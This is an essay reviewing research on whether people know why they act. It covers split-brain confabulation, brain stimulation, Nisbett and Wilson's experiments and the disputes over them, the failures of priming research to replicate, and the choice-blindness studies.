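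Stimulating other areas can make a person feel that she is about to act. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1991) stimulated the supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, in patients with epilepsy. Some felt an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same place sometimes moved it. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated seven patients during brain surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, further back, patients wanted to move a limb or their lips. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When they stimulated the premotor cortex, in front of the main movement area, patients moved but denied having moved.

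Hume only imagined his paralysed man, but some of Desmurget's patients felt that they had moved when they hadn't, and others moved without feeling anything. Felt intention and movement can therefore each occur without the other. When both occur, though, the electrical current might cause an urge that then causes the movement.

A patient who says "I want to move my arm" while her brain is being electrically stimulated is also giving a grounded report, because the urge causes her to say it. She just does not know what caused the urge.

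José Delgado (1969) described a stimulated patient who did offer reasons. Whenever Delgado turned on the current, the patient looked from side to side as if searching for something. Asked what was going on, the patient gave answers such as "I am looking for my slippers" and "I heard a noise." Penfield's patients may have responded differently because a twitching hand, unlike looking around a room, doesn't resemble anything a person would do on purpose. If so, people explain a movement when it resembles something they might have chosen to do and otherwise disown it, but this is only a guess from a handful of cases.

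Some people with brain damage disown even complex movements. *Alien hand phenomena* (2000) lists movements of a limb that the patient regards as foreign and unwilled among the conditions that doctors call "alien hand". If everyone has an interpreter, it doesn't always produce a reason. Gazzaniga could fairly answer that "my hand is acting by itself" is an explanation too, but that makes his hypothesis harder to test, because almost any answer except "I don't know" would then support it.

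### Doubts about the stories

P.S. may have been justifying his match, like Bortolotti's imaginary shopper Swati, rather than describing what caused it. His task was to match pictures, so he could have taken "why?" to mean "how does that card fit?" You do need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed, and saying so would answer that question. A caption in Scientific American has the patient make a stronger statement, that the right hemisphere chose the shovel to clean out the shed. That would be a claim about what caused the choice, but the words usually attributed to him don't go so far. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* changes the shed to a coop. This change is harmless, but writers have been retelling one boy's remark for decades, and the exact words matter here.

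The question "Why did you do that?" may also have encouraged him to give a reason, because it implies that he did it and had one. If the researchers had asked whether he knew why his hand was pointing there, he might have said no. They could also have told him that they sometimes showed pictures he would be unable to describe, and then seen whether he still talked about the shed. The Coke story is less open to the first doubt, because a person who says where he is going is usually stating an aim, but it is a single anecdote.

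Another of Gazzaniga's favourite examples is weaker evidence. According to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*, he flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. Asked why, the patient said nobody wants a sad face around. But many people who read only the word "face" would draw a smiling one. Unless the patient usually drew neutral faces when "smile" didn't appear, we can't say the word caused the smile, or that his explanation was wrong.

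One of Gazzaniga's own experiments, with Alan Kingstone, shows how much such checks matter. They flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as though he had combined the words in his brain. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building. Each hemisphere had controlled the drawing hand in turn, and the words had been combined only on the paper.

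Countless studies also rest on only a dozen or so patients, according to Discover, and P.S. was unusual even among them. The right hemisphere can follow a written command only if it can process language, and Gazzaniga now says that most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language. P.S. could use Scrabble letters to answer questions whose key words only his right hemisphere had received. Asked in this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he regularly said aloud that he would be a draftsman. If both answers were sincere, his stated goal depended on which hemisphere he used to answer. At about age two he had severe seizures that began on the left side of his brain, which may be why he developed so much language on the right. LeDoux and colleagues warned against taking his case, which shows what can exist, as evidence of what is normal.

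Myers (1984) argues that split-brain patients probably represent the normal brain, because both hemispheres are intact and had developed before the surgery. Myers also acknowledges the worry that years of epilepsy had changed how the patients' brains worked. That worry is hard to dismiss for P.S., who had early seizures and unusual language.

### How divided the patients are

Researchers also disagree about how much information still crosses between the hemispheres. Corballis (2010) describes a patient who could judge whether a line on his left would meet a line on his right if extended. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on split-brain patients who could respond with either hand, or in words, to things on either side of their visual field. They concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person.

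Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found the classic divisions again in three newer patients. Gazzaniga co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. In one test, a researcher touched a blindfolded patient's finger and the patient had to show where. A patient known as TJ was right 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the touched hand, but only 4 times out of 30 with the other. She also insisted that she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand. A fourth patient, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the corpus callosum in place, located all 20 touches correctly, including 10 answered with the other hand.

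TJ also gave an explanation much like those of P.S. She tried to copy a pattern of coloured blocks with her right hand, couldn't even arrange them in a square, and said that something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five out of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues call this an anecdote and suggest that she was rationalising. But her explanation was fairly reasonable, because the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand, is often worse than the right at spatial patterns, and a person might well experience that as trouble seeing.

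These results don't refute Pinto. The visual tests required spoken answers, so they didn't check whether patients could respond with either hand to things on either side. Some tests were also very short. Patient NR named three out of five objects in his left hand, which the researchers counted as no better than guessing because it narrowly missed statistical significance. A test with only five objects is weak evidence that he couldn't identify them by touch.

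Bekir and colleagues suggest that Pinto's patients may have used "cross-cueing", in which one hemisphere produces a movement or sensation that gives the other a clue. For example, a patient might feel his left hand begin to trace a circle and say "ball". This is literal self-inference, since he learns what he has seen by noticing what his body is doing.

Split-brain patients generally say they feel like one person. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that this unity is only apparent. The patients' own reports can't settle the question, because if P.S. could confidently explain a choice without knowing about the snow, he could also confidently say he was one person without knowing what his right hemisphere was doing.

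If Pinto is right, some information about the snow may have reached P.S.'s speech areas after all. That would make his answer more surprising, because he would have had a clue to the real cause and still talked about the chicken shed.

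## Experiments that plant an influence and ask for the reason

Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew why P.S.'s left hand chose the shovel because they had shown him the snow scene. Psychologists can't hide a picture from half of an ordinary person's brain, but they can plant an influence in some people's surroundings and leave it out of others'. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) describe a common version of this design, in which experimenters change part of a situation, let people respond, and then ask them how the changed part affected their response.

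Suppose a restaurant tosses a coin to seat each of 200 diners in a room with slow music or a silent one, and the diners with music order more desserts. The coin makes it unlikely that most of the hungry diners ended up in the same room, so the music probably caused the extra desserts. If every diner says the music made no difference, some of them are wrong. But each diner ate only once, so the restaurant can't tell which of them would have skipped dessert in silence. In the invented example of the ten pairs of flats, the agent could swap the noise levels and see which of the woman's choices changed.

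### Causes that people overlooked

Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small experiments of this kind. In one, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Some pairs were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt the detergent Tide. The students then did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Averaged over eight such cues, students gave the expected word 10% of the time without the cue and 20% of the time with it. When the experimenters asked why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of the students could still remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

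Many of these answers may have been right. Of every 100 students who had memorised the relevant pair, about 20 gave the expected word, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. Even for the other 10, the pair may have worked only because the student had seen Tide at home, in which case he named one actual cause and missed another. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their planted influences may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that people may often have been right to think something else mattered more.

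The students did worse when the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs. About a third said that the pairs had probably affected them, but for each word, that number didn't match the number actually influenced. Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each of the eight words by dividing the number of students who claimed an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The ratios ran from 0 to 244%. A ratio of 244% means that for every ten students estimated to have been influenced, about 24 claimed an influence. The students missed some influences and claimed others that didn't exist, so caution alone can't explain their errors. The highest ratios may overstate the false claims, because the estimated number of influenced students is a small difference between two groups, and if chance makes it too small, the ratio becomes too large.

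In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson tried to influence shoppers by changing the smell of the garments. This didn't work, but they noticed that position mattered. When they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, the shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. In a similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people again favoured the garment on the right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining a choice. When the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a "madman". Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

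Another experiment tested whether people know how their liking for someone affects how they judge his traits. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and half saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their overall liking for him had affected their judgments of these traits. Students who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

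Nisbett and Wilson say that these students got cause and effect precisely backwards, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. The teacher's manner must have caused the difference in how students rated his accent, since the accent didn't change. But once the accent had begun to irritate them, it could have made them like him even less. To rule this out, the experimenters would have had to vary the accent and keep his manner the same.

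### Reasons that made no difference

Some of the planted influences had no measurable effect, but people still said that they had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies, a physical description of the baby from others, and both from a third set. Average ratings of the passage's emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale between students who had read each description and those who had not. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said that the description had increased the impact.

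This looks like the mistake Ruth made about quiet flats. If 86% of readers were right that the crib increased the impact, the average difference could hardly be near zero, even if it put off the rest. But the students may have been trying to be helpful. An experimenter who asks someone how a paragraph affected her seems to expect that it did, and Nisbett and Wilson allow that such expectations could have contributed to their answers.

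They also found that people don't accept every suggestion. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall and some with the projector out of focus. Neither problem lowered their ratings of the film. Of the students who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, but only 27% of those who watched the blurred film said the same about the focus.

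Nisbett and Wilson say they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Their results therefore can't show how often people misexplain themselves in ordinary life, just as a set of optical illusions can't show how often people misjudge distances. However, they add that most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and that many they expected to have no effect did. This makes the bias in their choices less serious, but it also means that two professional psychologists predicted the effects no better than the participants reported them.

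### Maier and the two cords

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on much older work. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People quickly found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. When they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set one cord moving. Within 45 seconds, people typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

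Maier then asked them how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord didn't help anyone as a hint. He showed some people this hint before the real one. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped, and denied that the moving cord had. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the people who correctly credited the moving cord may not have remembered its influence. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a bare cord does, so anyone guessing what gave them the idea would probably choose the weight.

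Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point out that those who said the solution came to them in a single step didn't report the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. They suggest that a thought which leads straight to an action may stay in mind so briefly that the person forgets it before anyone asks. This explains well why people left out the hint, but not so well why people credited the useless one, because forgetting the moving cord wouldn't by itself make anyone credit the twirling weight. Those who credited the weight must have either inferred that it helped or misremembered its influence.

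### Shared theories of what moves people

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain a response, they judge how plausible each possible cause is. They base these judgements on beliefs they held before the event, or could have formed without it. Some of these beliefs are explicit rules, such as that drivers stop when the light changes. Others are assumptions that people in a culture share, or generalisations from experience, like a golfer's belief that bad rounds make him grumpy. If none of these fits, people look for a cause whose meaning resembles that of the effect. Carruthers thinks people have more evidence to go on than this.

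On this theory, people's reports will be correct when the real cause is plausible and comes easily to mind, and when there are few other plausible candidates. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. People's reports will be poor when the cause seems too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they looked at some nightgowns. They will also overlook causes that consist of something not happening. Someone may get the impression that a colleague dislikes her from the fact that he never says anything friendly, and then attribute it to a remark he did make.

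The theory fits Storms and Nisbett's earlier experiment on people with insomnia. They gave some of them a placebo and said it would make them alert and speed up their hearts. These people reported falling asleep 28% faster than on earlier nights, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms they would otherwise have attributed to their worries. Others, who believed the pill would relax them, reported taking 42% longer. When the researchers asked what had changed, people mentioned exams, roommates and girlfriends, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pills. Worries are a much more plausible cause of lost sleep than beliefs about a pill. However, the sleep times were self-reported.

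If people use shared theories to explain their actions, someone who wasn't there should give the same explanation. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when more bystanders are present. Their participants persistently denied that the other bystanders had affected them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part, those people also predicted that the number of bystanders would make no difference.

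Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this more systematically. Women read a long application from a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied whether readers learned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether they expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was, then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't read the application saw a short description of each factor and predicted how it would influence them.

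Nisbett and Wilson correlated the readers' average reports with the measured effects and with the observers' average predictions. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they don't match.

| Rating | Readers' reports and measured effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
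| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows a good academic record should count. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98, and about as inaccurate about the other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same theories. On this view, even a correct report about the academic record isn't grounded, because the reader would have said the same even if the record had not affected her rating.

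### What an average can hide

In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's data gave clear evidence that people do have access to their mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson's position was unfalsifiable. This complaint has some basis. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. But when they discuss people who do explain themselves better than observers can, they attribute this to knowledge of private facts, such as what the person was paying attention to, and still deny that the person has any access to the process.

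Comparing averages can also mislead. Suppose the spilled coffee makes the applicant seem human to Anna, who likes her two points more as a result, and careless to Beth, who likes her two points less. Each woman knows how the coffee affected her and reports it accurately. The average reported effect and the average actual effect are then both zero. Observers who predict that the coffee will make no difference are also right on average, though none of them could have said how either woman reacted. So observers could seem to do as well as the readers even if every reader had perfect access to her own mind.

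This doesn't vindicate the readers' reports about liking, sympathy and flexibility. If every reader had described her own reaction correctly, the average report would have matched the average effect, and it didn't. But those results are uncertain because each correlation comes from only five pairs of averages, one for each fact about the applicant. If we treat the five facts as a sample, the usual formula gives a 95% range of about −0.85 to 0.91 around a correlation of 0.14. The readers may have been much more accurate than that correlation suggests, or their reports may have tended to run opposite to the actual effects. Morris and colleagues later avoided both problems by measuring each person's own choices many times.

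Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *Online versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the experiment. People who were forming an impression of the applicant again misreported what had influenced them. But in a new condition, people were told only to memorise the information, and their reports matched the measured effects. Perhaps people who form an impression as they read remember the impression but lose track of what produced it. People who have only memorised the facts must form their judgement afterwards from what they remember, and can then report those facts. If so, how well people know their reasons depends partly on when they form their judgement.

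*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the results don't hold up once we account for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants. It also argues that comparing participants with observers isn't a clean test, because both groups are answering the same odd question from a psychologist. If both try to give the expected answer, they will agree however much the participants know about themselves. This is a serious objection to the evidence from the near-perfect match between readers and observers. It is weaker against the stocking experiment, where shoppers denied the influence that the interviewer had just suggested.

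### Reporting thoughts and explaining differences

Ericsson and Simon defended people's reports about their thinking by specifying which ones to trust. They argued that people can report whatever they are attending to at the time, but may have forgotten it a few seconds later, and can only infer what they never attended to. On this view, when people say false things about themselves, the experimenter has often asked them for information they never had.

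They cite an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter on electric shocks. Some participants took a pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling. They then accepted four times as much current as people who could blame these symptoms only on the shocks. The experimenter told each of them, "I notice that you took more shock than average," and asked why. A typical participant said he didn't really know, then recalled building radios at 13 or 14 and suggested that he might have got used to shocks. Only three of the 12 said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. Ericsson and Simon observe that nobody could answer the question by remembering his own thoughts, because those thoughts didn't include a comparison with another group.

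This is a good defence of people's memories, but it involves conceding a lot about causes. Anyone who says "I chose it because it was quiet" is also making a claim about what she would have done if the flat had been noisy. She can't remember that hypothetical choice, even if she remembers thinking about the quiet. Hume had made much the same point about the connection between a motive and an act. Ericsson and Simon find little to dispute in the 1977 experiments themselves. They note that Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they attended to, what they planned and what intermediate results they reached, which is nearly everything Ericsson and Simon think people can report.

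Their complaint about delay is strongest where people had to remember something from days earlier. In a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high school students gave their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, a persuasive student working for the researchers argued them out of their views in a group discussion. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers. On average, students who had first favoured busing remembered opposing it. Someone who can't remember her earlier opinion can't give the reasons she had for it. But Nisbett and Wilson asked most of their own questions within seconds or minutes, and they also expected answers to become more stereotyped with time.

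Ericsson and Simon cite much better results from experiments in which people sorted cards and stated their rule on every trial. In one, by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. That is strong evidence that a consciously stated rule can guide what someone does, but it may not apply to choices like the stockings. A person who has to announce a rule before every card will probably adopt one and stick to it, whatever she would have done otherwise.

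Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested whether thinking aloud changes how people think. Twenty-four students did anagrams, pattern puzzles, mental addition and choices between gambles, sometimes silently and sometimes while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy at choosing the better gamble by 20 percentage points and lowered their accuracy at addition by 14. It didn't significantly affect their accuracy on the anagrams or pattern puzzles. When the students worked silently and described their thoughts immediately afterwards, they forgot or made up a substantial amount in all four tasks. The researchers judged this by comparing the later accounts with what students said while thinking aloud, which is an imperfect standard if thinking aloud changes the thinking. Still, asking people right after a task doesn't guarantee a true account,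 and asking during the task can change the thinking the experimenter wants to study.

### What the shoppers may have known

Delay doesn't explain the stocking study, since shoppers gave their reasons as soon as they had chosen. Some critics have argued instead that the shoppers had real reasons for thinking the pairs differed, and wouldn't have chosen as they did without those reasons. Don Locke and Donald Pennington made the more modest point that even if these shoppers were rationalising, reasons might still sometimes explain what people do. The historian Ruth Leys discusses this dispute in *I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks* (Sutton, 2024), an interview published with an extract from her book on priming research.

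Whether the shoppers had real reasons depends on how position affected them, which Nisbett and Wilson say isn't obvious. They suggest that people may have been "shopping around", not choosing the first garments in case a later one was better. A shopper who does this may run out of stockings, take the last pair, and think of its fine knit only when the interviewer asks. Or, as Bortolotti allows, the last pair may look finer to her because of its position, in which case she reports her real reason and her only mistake is about the stockings. The published study gives only the choices and the explanations, which fit either account.

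On either account, any shopper influenced by position was wrong to deny that it had an effect. The study is therefore better evidence that people overlook causes than that they invent reasons.

*Telling Just What We Know* argues not only that sceptics look at the wrong target, but also that they confuse introspection with reasoning and retrospection. When an interviewer asks a shopper why she chose a pair, she has to think back and work out an answer. If she gets it wrong, her reasoning or memory may have failed even though her awareness of choosing was accurate. This is a fair correction to the claim that the study discredits introspection, but it doesn't give us any more confidence in the reasons people give, because they are nearly always asked for them after the event.

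### Unconscious influences after the priming failures

By the 2000s many psychologists believed that small cues outside people's awareness routinely steer complex behaviour. Much of the evidence came from priming, in which exposure to a word or image affects a later response. In the best-known experiment, by John Bargh, people who had read words related to old age seemed to walk more slowly as they left the laboratory, without realising the words had influenced them. In the book extract published with Sutton's interview, Leys writes that Bargh considered Nisbett and Wilson's article a decisive influence on his thinking about priming.

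In 2012 a Belgian team reported that it couldn't reproduce the slow walking. Daniel Kahneman had praised the experiment the year before in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but he now warned priming researchers in a letter to *Nature* that he saw a "train wreck looming". According to Leys, Kahneman concluded ten years later that the researchers had failed to repair the damage and that the field was effectively dead.

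If the words never slowed anyone down, the participants who said they noticed no influence were right. Researchers had taken these answers as a sign that the influence was unconscious. Leys also points out that psychologists kept using self-reports to establish that people were unaware of a prime, even though Nisbett and Wilson had cast doubt on self-reports of this kind.

In their 2014 review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argued that research had not established any significant role for unconscious influences on decisions. Much of their criticism concerns how experimenters measure awareness. People who don't mention a cue may have been unaware of it, but they may also have thought it not worth mentioning, forgotten it, or used a slightly different rule that led to the same choices. Ericsson and Simon had raised this last possibility about experiments in which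 people learned to say certain words because the experimenter kept saying "good" after them. When researchers asked more careful questions straight after the last trial, they generally found that the people who had learned also knew what was being rewarded, or something closely related.

Other psychologists published replies alongside the review. Holland, Veling and two colleagues (2014) accused Newell and Shanks of biased sampling, at least in the areas of research that the critics knew best. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted the criticism of how researchers measure awareness, but thought that the review understated the evidence for unconscious influences. They argued that the mind's structure makes it likely that what people do will sometimes differ from what they can report. *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014) supported the review and also found no convincing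 evidence that supposedly unconscious processes make better decisions.

The 1977 experiments don't depend on the slow-walking result. Remembering "ocean-moon" made students more likely to think of Tide, which is a much smaller effect than changing how fast someone walks. The experiments also didn't depend on hidden stimuli. The students remembered the word pairs and the shoppers could see where the stockings lay, but they missed the effect. In 2026 it is still reasonable to believe that people sometimes miss such effects and sometimes claim effects that didn't occur. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that people explain themselves no better than strangers would. That claim relies heavily on Nisbett and Bellows's averages, and Beauvois and Cambon found that changing the instructions was enough to make people's reports match the effects.

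Some influences that people seem unlikely to mention have held up much better than priming. In "Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real", a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, the philosopher Joshua Knobe notes that people tend to avoid risk after reading one description of a choice and to seek it after reading another that is logically equivalent. He concludes that framing effects are real but don't support the old picture in which all sorts of little things, down to the decor of a room, shift people's judgements.

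Suppose a doctor reads that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, and chooses it over a gamble that might save everyone or no one. She says she chose it because it was sure to save 200 people. She may be right, even if she would have gambled had she read instead that 400 would die. In that case the wording affected her choice by making the 200 survivors seem more important, and her explanation is correct but incomplete. To find out whether she recognised this effect, an experimenter would have to ask what she would have chosen with the other wording and compare her answer with the choices of doctors who had read it.

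## Experiments that switch the choice or defeat the stated reasons

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but they could not identify which shoppers had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify false reasons in individuals, which they reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly gave them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. If someone praised a feature that only the rejected photograph had, that feature could not be why she had chosen the other one.

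### Handing over the wrong face

The researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women. For each pair, an experimenter held up the two photographs and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, the participant had to pick it up and explain their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

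The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The others noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even people who had unlimited time and saw quite dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. At the end, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd, then described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the photographs they suspected. With these later reports included, people detected at most 26% of all the switches. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

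Some explanations fitted only the new face, as when someone who had picked a blonde mentioned dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile although the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Many, such as "nice eyes", were general enough to fit either face. A person who gives a general reason like this while holding the wrong photograph may therefore be giving the real reason for the original choice.

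Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so the researchers also tried switching opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012, *Lifting the Veil of Morality*) asked people about moral principles and current controversies, using a trick paper survey that reversed two of their answers. When participants discussed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. These arguments can't be what led them to their original answers. But someone who finds an opinion on her own form has good evidence that she gave it, and may conclude that she misread the question the first time.

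### Real and invented reasons that sound alike

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) ran a new experiment with 80 people to test whether people sound less sure of themselves when they explain a choice they never made. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of switched choices, leaving out the switches that people had detected. They used more than 30 measures, including pauses, laughter, the complexity of the wording and expressions of doubt such as "I suppose".

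They found only two differences, both in a group whom the experimenter encouraged to talk for up to a minute. This group used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives when explaining real choices. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce two differences of this size, and neither appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment. The method was sensitive enough to find more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations.

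The researchers therefore raised the possibility, which they said still needed testing, that explanations of real choices also contain a lot of confabulation. But two explanations can sound alike and have different sources. The 2006 paper cites software that distinguishes lies from true statements by their wording, and is right only about 60–65% of the time. That doesn't mean people who tell the truth are lying. Everyone in the experiment was also looking at a face and saying what was attractive about it, so it is not surprising that they all talked about eyes and hair. The fact that a listener can't tell from the wording whether someone is giving her real reason doesn't show that real reasons are rare.

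### Noticing a switch and saying nothing

These experiments count a person as blind to a switch if she doesn't mention it. In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that some participants may suspect a switch but not want to admit this to the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues replied that many participants were utterly surprised to learn about the trick. In the 2005 experiment, they had also described a switching experiment to people who showed no sign of having noticed anything, and 84% of those who had missed every switch said they would notice such a change. It would be odd for someone who had noticed the switches and kept quiet to say this.

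However, people mention more switches when asked about them. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) switched faces on a computer screen for 32 people in Singapore, who typed their explanations. The participants reported 17% of the switches as they happened, close to the original figure, and 12 of them reported at least one. Another 12 described the switches when the researchers later asked whether there had been any problems with the task.

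Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find out how many people notice switches without reporting them. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. For eight of the pairs, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils. At the end, the researchers told them about the switches, showed them all the pairs again and asked them to mark the ones for which they had seen the wrong photograph.

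People reported 56% of the switches at once and identified 84% afterwards, including 83% of those they hadn't reported at the time. The researchers had really switched 90% of the pairs that people marked, so people were not marking pairs at random. Ten people had never mentioned a switch while explaining their choices, but they identified about as many as everyone else. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

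Eight of the ten also said that they had given reasons for choosing photographs they hadn't chosen. One participant looked surprised by the first two switches, then gave reasons for picking those photographs. If these people knew what they were doing, they were justifying a choice, like the imaginary shopper Swati, not explaining what had caused it, so they weren't confabulating. An experimenter who had only the reasons they gave would have counted all of them as blind to their own choices.

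The pupil measurements support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Pupils widen when something surprises a person. On average, people's pupils were wider when they saw a switched photograph than when they saw the one they had chosen, even when they didn't report the switch at the time. But the brain can react to something unexpected without the person being aware of it. An earlier study by Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils after unreported switches, and those researchers thought the participants were working harder without knowing why.

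In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much as in the earlier studies. They reported 60% of the switches at once but identified only 43% afterwards. Of the switches they hadn't reported, they identified 29%. They neither reported nor identified about a quarter of all the switches, yet their pupils widened at these too. They may have noticed these switches and then forgotten them, or never been aware of them.

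The faces were hard to remember, which makes the 29% difficult to interpret. People later failed to identify nearly half of the switches they had themselves pointed out, so they probably also forgot some that they had noticed silently. We can make a rough correction for this. Suppose people silently noticed a share *d* of the unreported switches and later identified 53% of those, the same proportion as for the switches they had reported. They also wrongly marked about 9% of the pairs that the computer hadn't switched, so suppose they marked 9% of the unnoticed switches by luck. Then

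0.53*d* + 0.09(1 − *d*) = 0.29

which gives a *d* of about 0.45. On these assumptions, people noticed a little under half of the switches they kept quiet about. The true share could be higher, because people probably remember a switch better if they have talked about it.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of silent detection conclusive, which is too strong. They tested only 64 people across two experiments. Each person went through eight switches, and people reported more of them as the task went on, so many of the later results come from people who were already suspicious. On the first switch in the first experiment, only 10 of the 41 people said anything, although 31 identified it later. Some of those 31 may have caught a later switch and only then begun to wonder about the first.

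Using a computer also affects whether people report a switch. Of 13 people who had reported some switches but not others, 11 said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Someone who points at a photograph and watches an experimenter slide it across the table can't explain a switch that way. People also reported far more switches in the new experiments than the 13% reported in 2005, so we can't use them to work out how many of the silent participants in 2005 had noticed something.

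Another limit is that people identified the switches only after learning that there had been some. Merely claiming to have noticed them would be weak evidence at that point. In the second experiment, all 22 people who answered said they had noticed the switches, but only 11 of 20 had mentioned them earlier, when asked whether anything about the experiment was special. In the first experiment, 30 of the 41 people mentioned the switches when asked this, including some who had said nothing about them while explaining their choices. Nobody had yet told them what to look for, so their answers are the best evidence that people keep quiet about switches they have noticed.

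### Remembering a choice without noticing the switch

A person could pass the identification test without having noticed the switch when it happened. Suppose she remembers choosing a photograph of a lake and explaining why she chose one of a forest, but hasn't compared the two memories. When the researchers tell her that the computer switched some photographs, she compares them and discovers the mismatch.

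*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) provides some evidence that this can happen. In the study, 88 participants rated how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces on a scale from 1 to 10. A computer then showed them each face again with its rating and asked them to give written reasons for ten of the ratings. It had changed three of those ten ratings by three points. Participants detected 40.5% of the changes.

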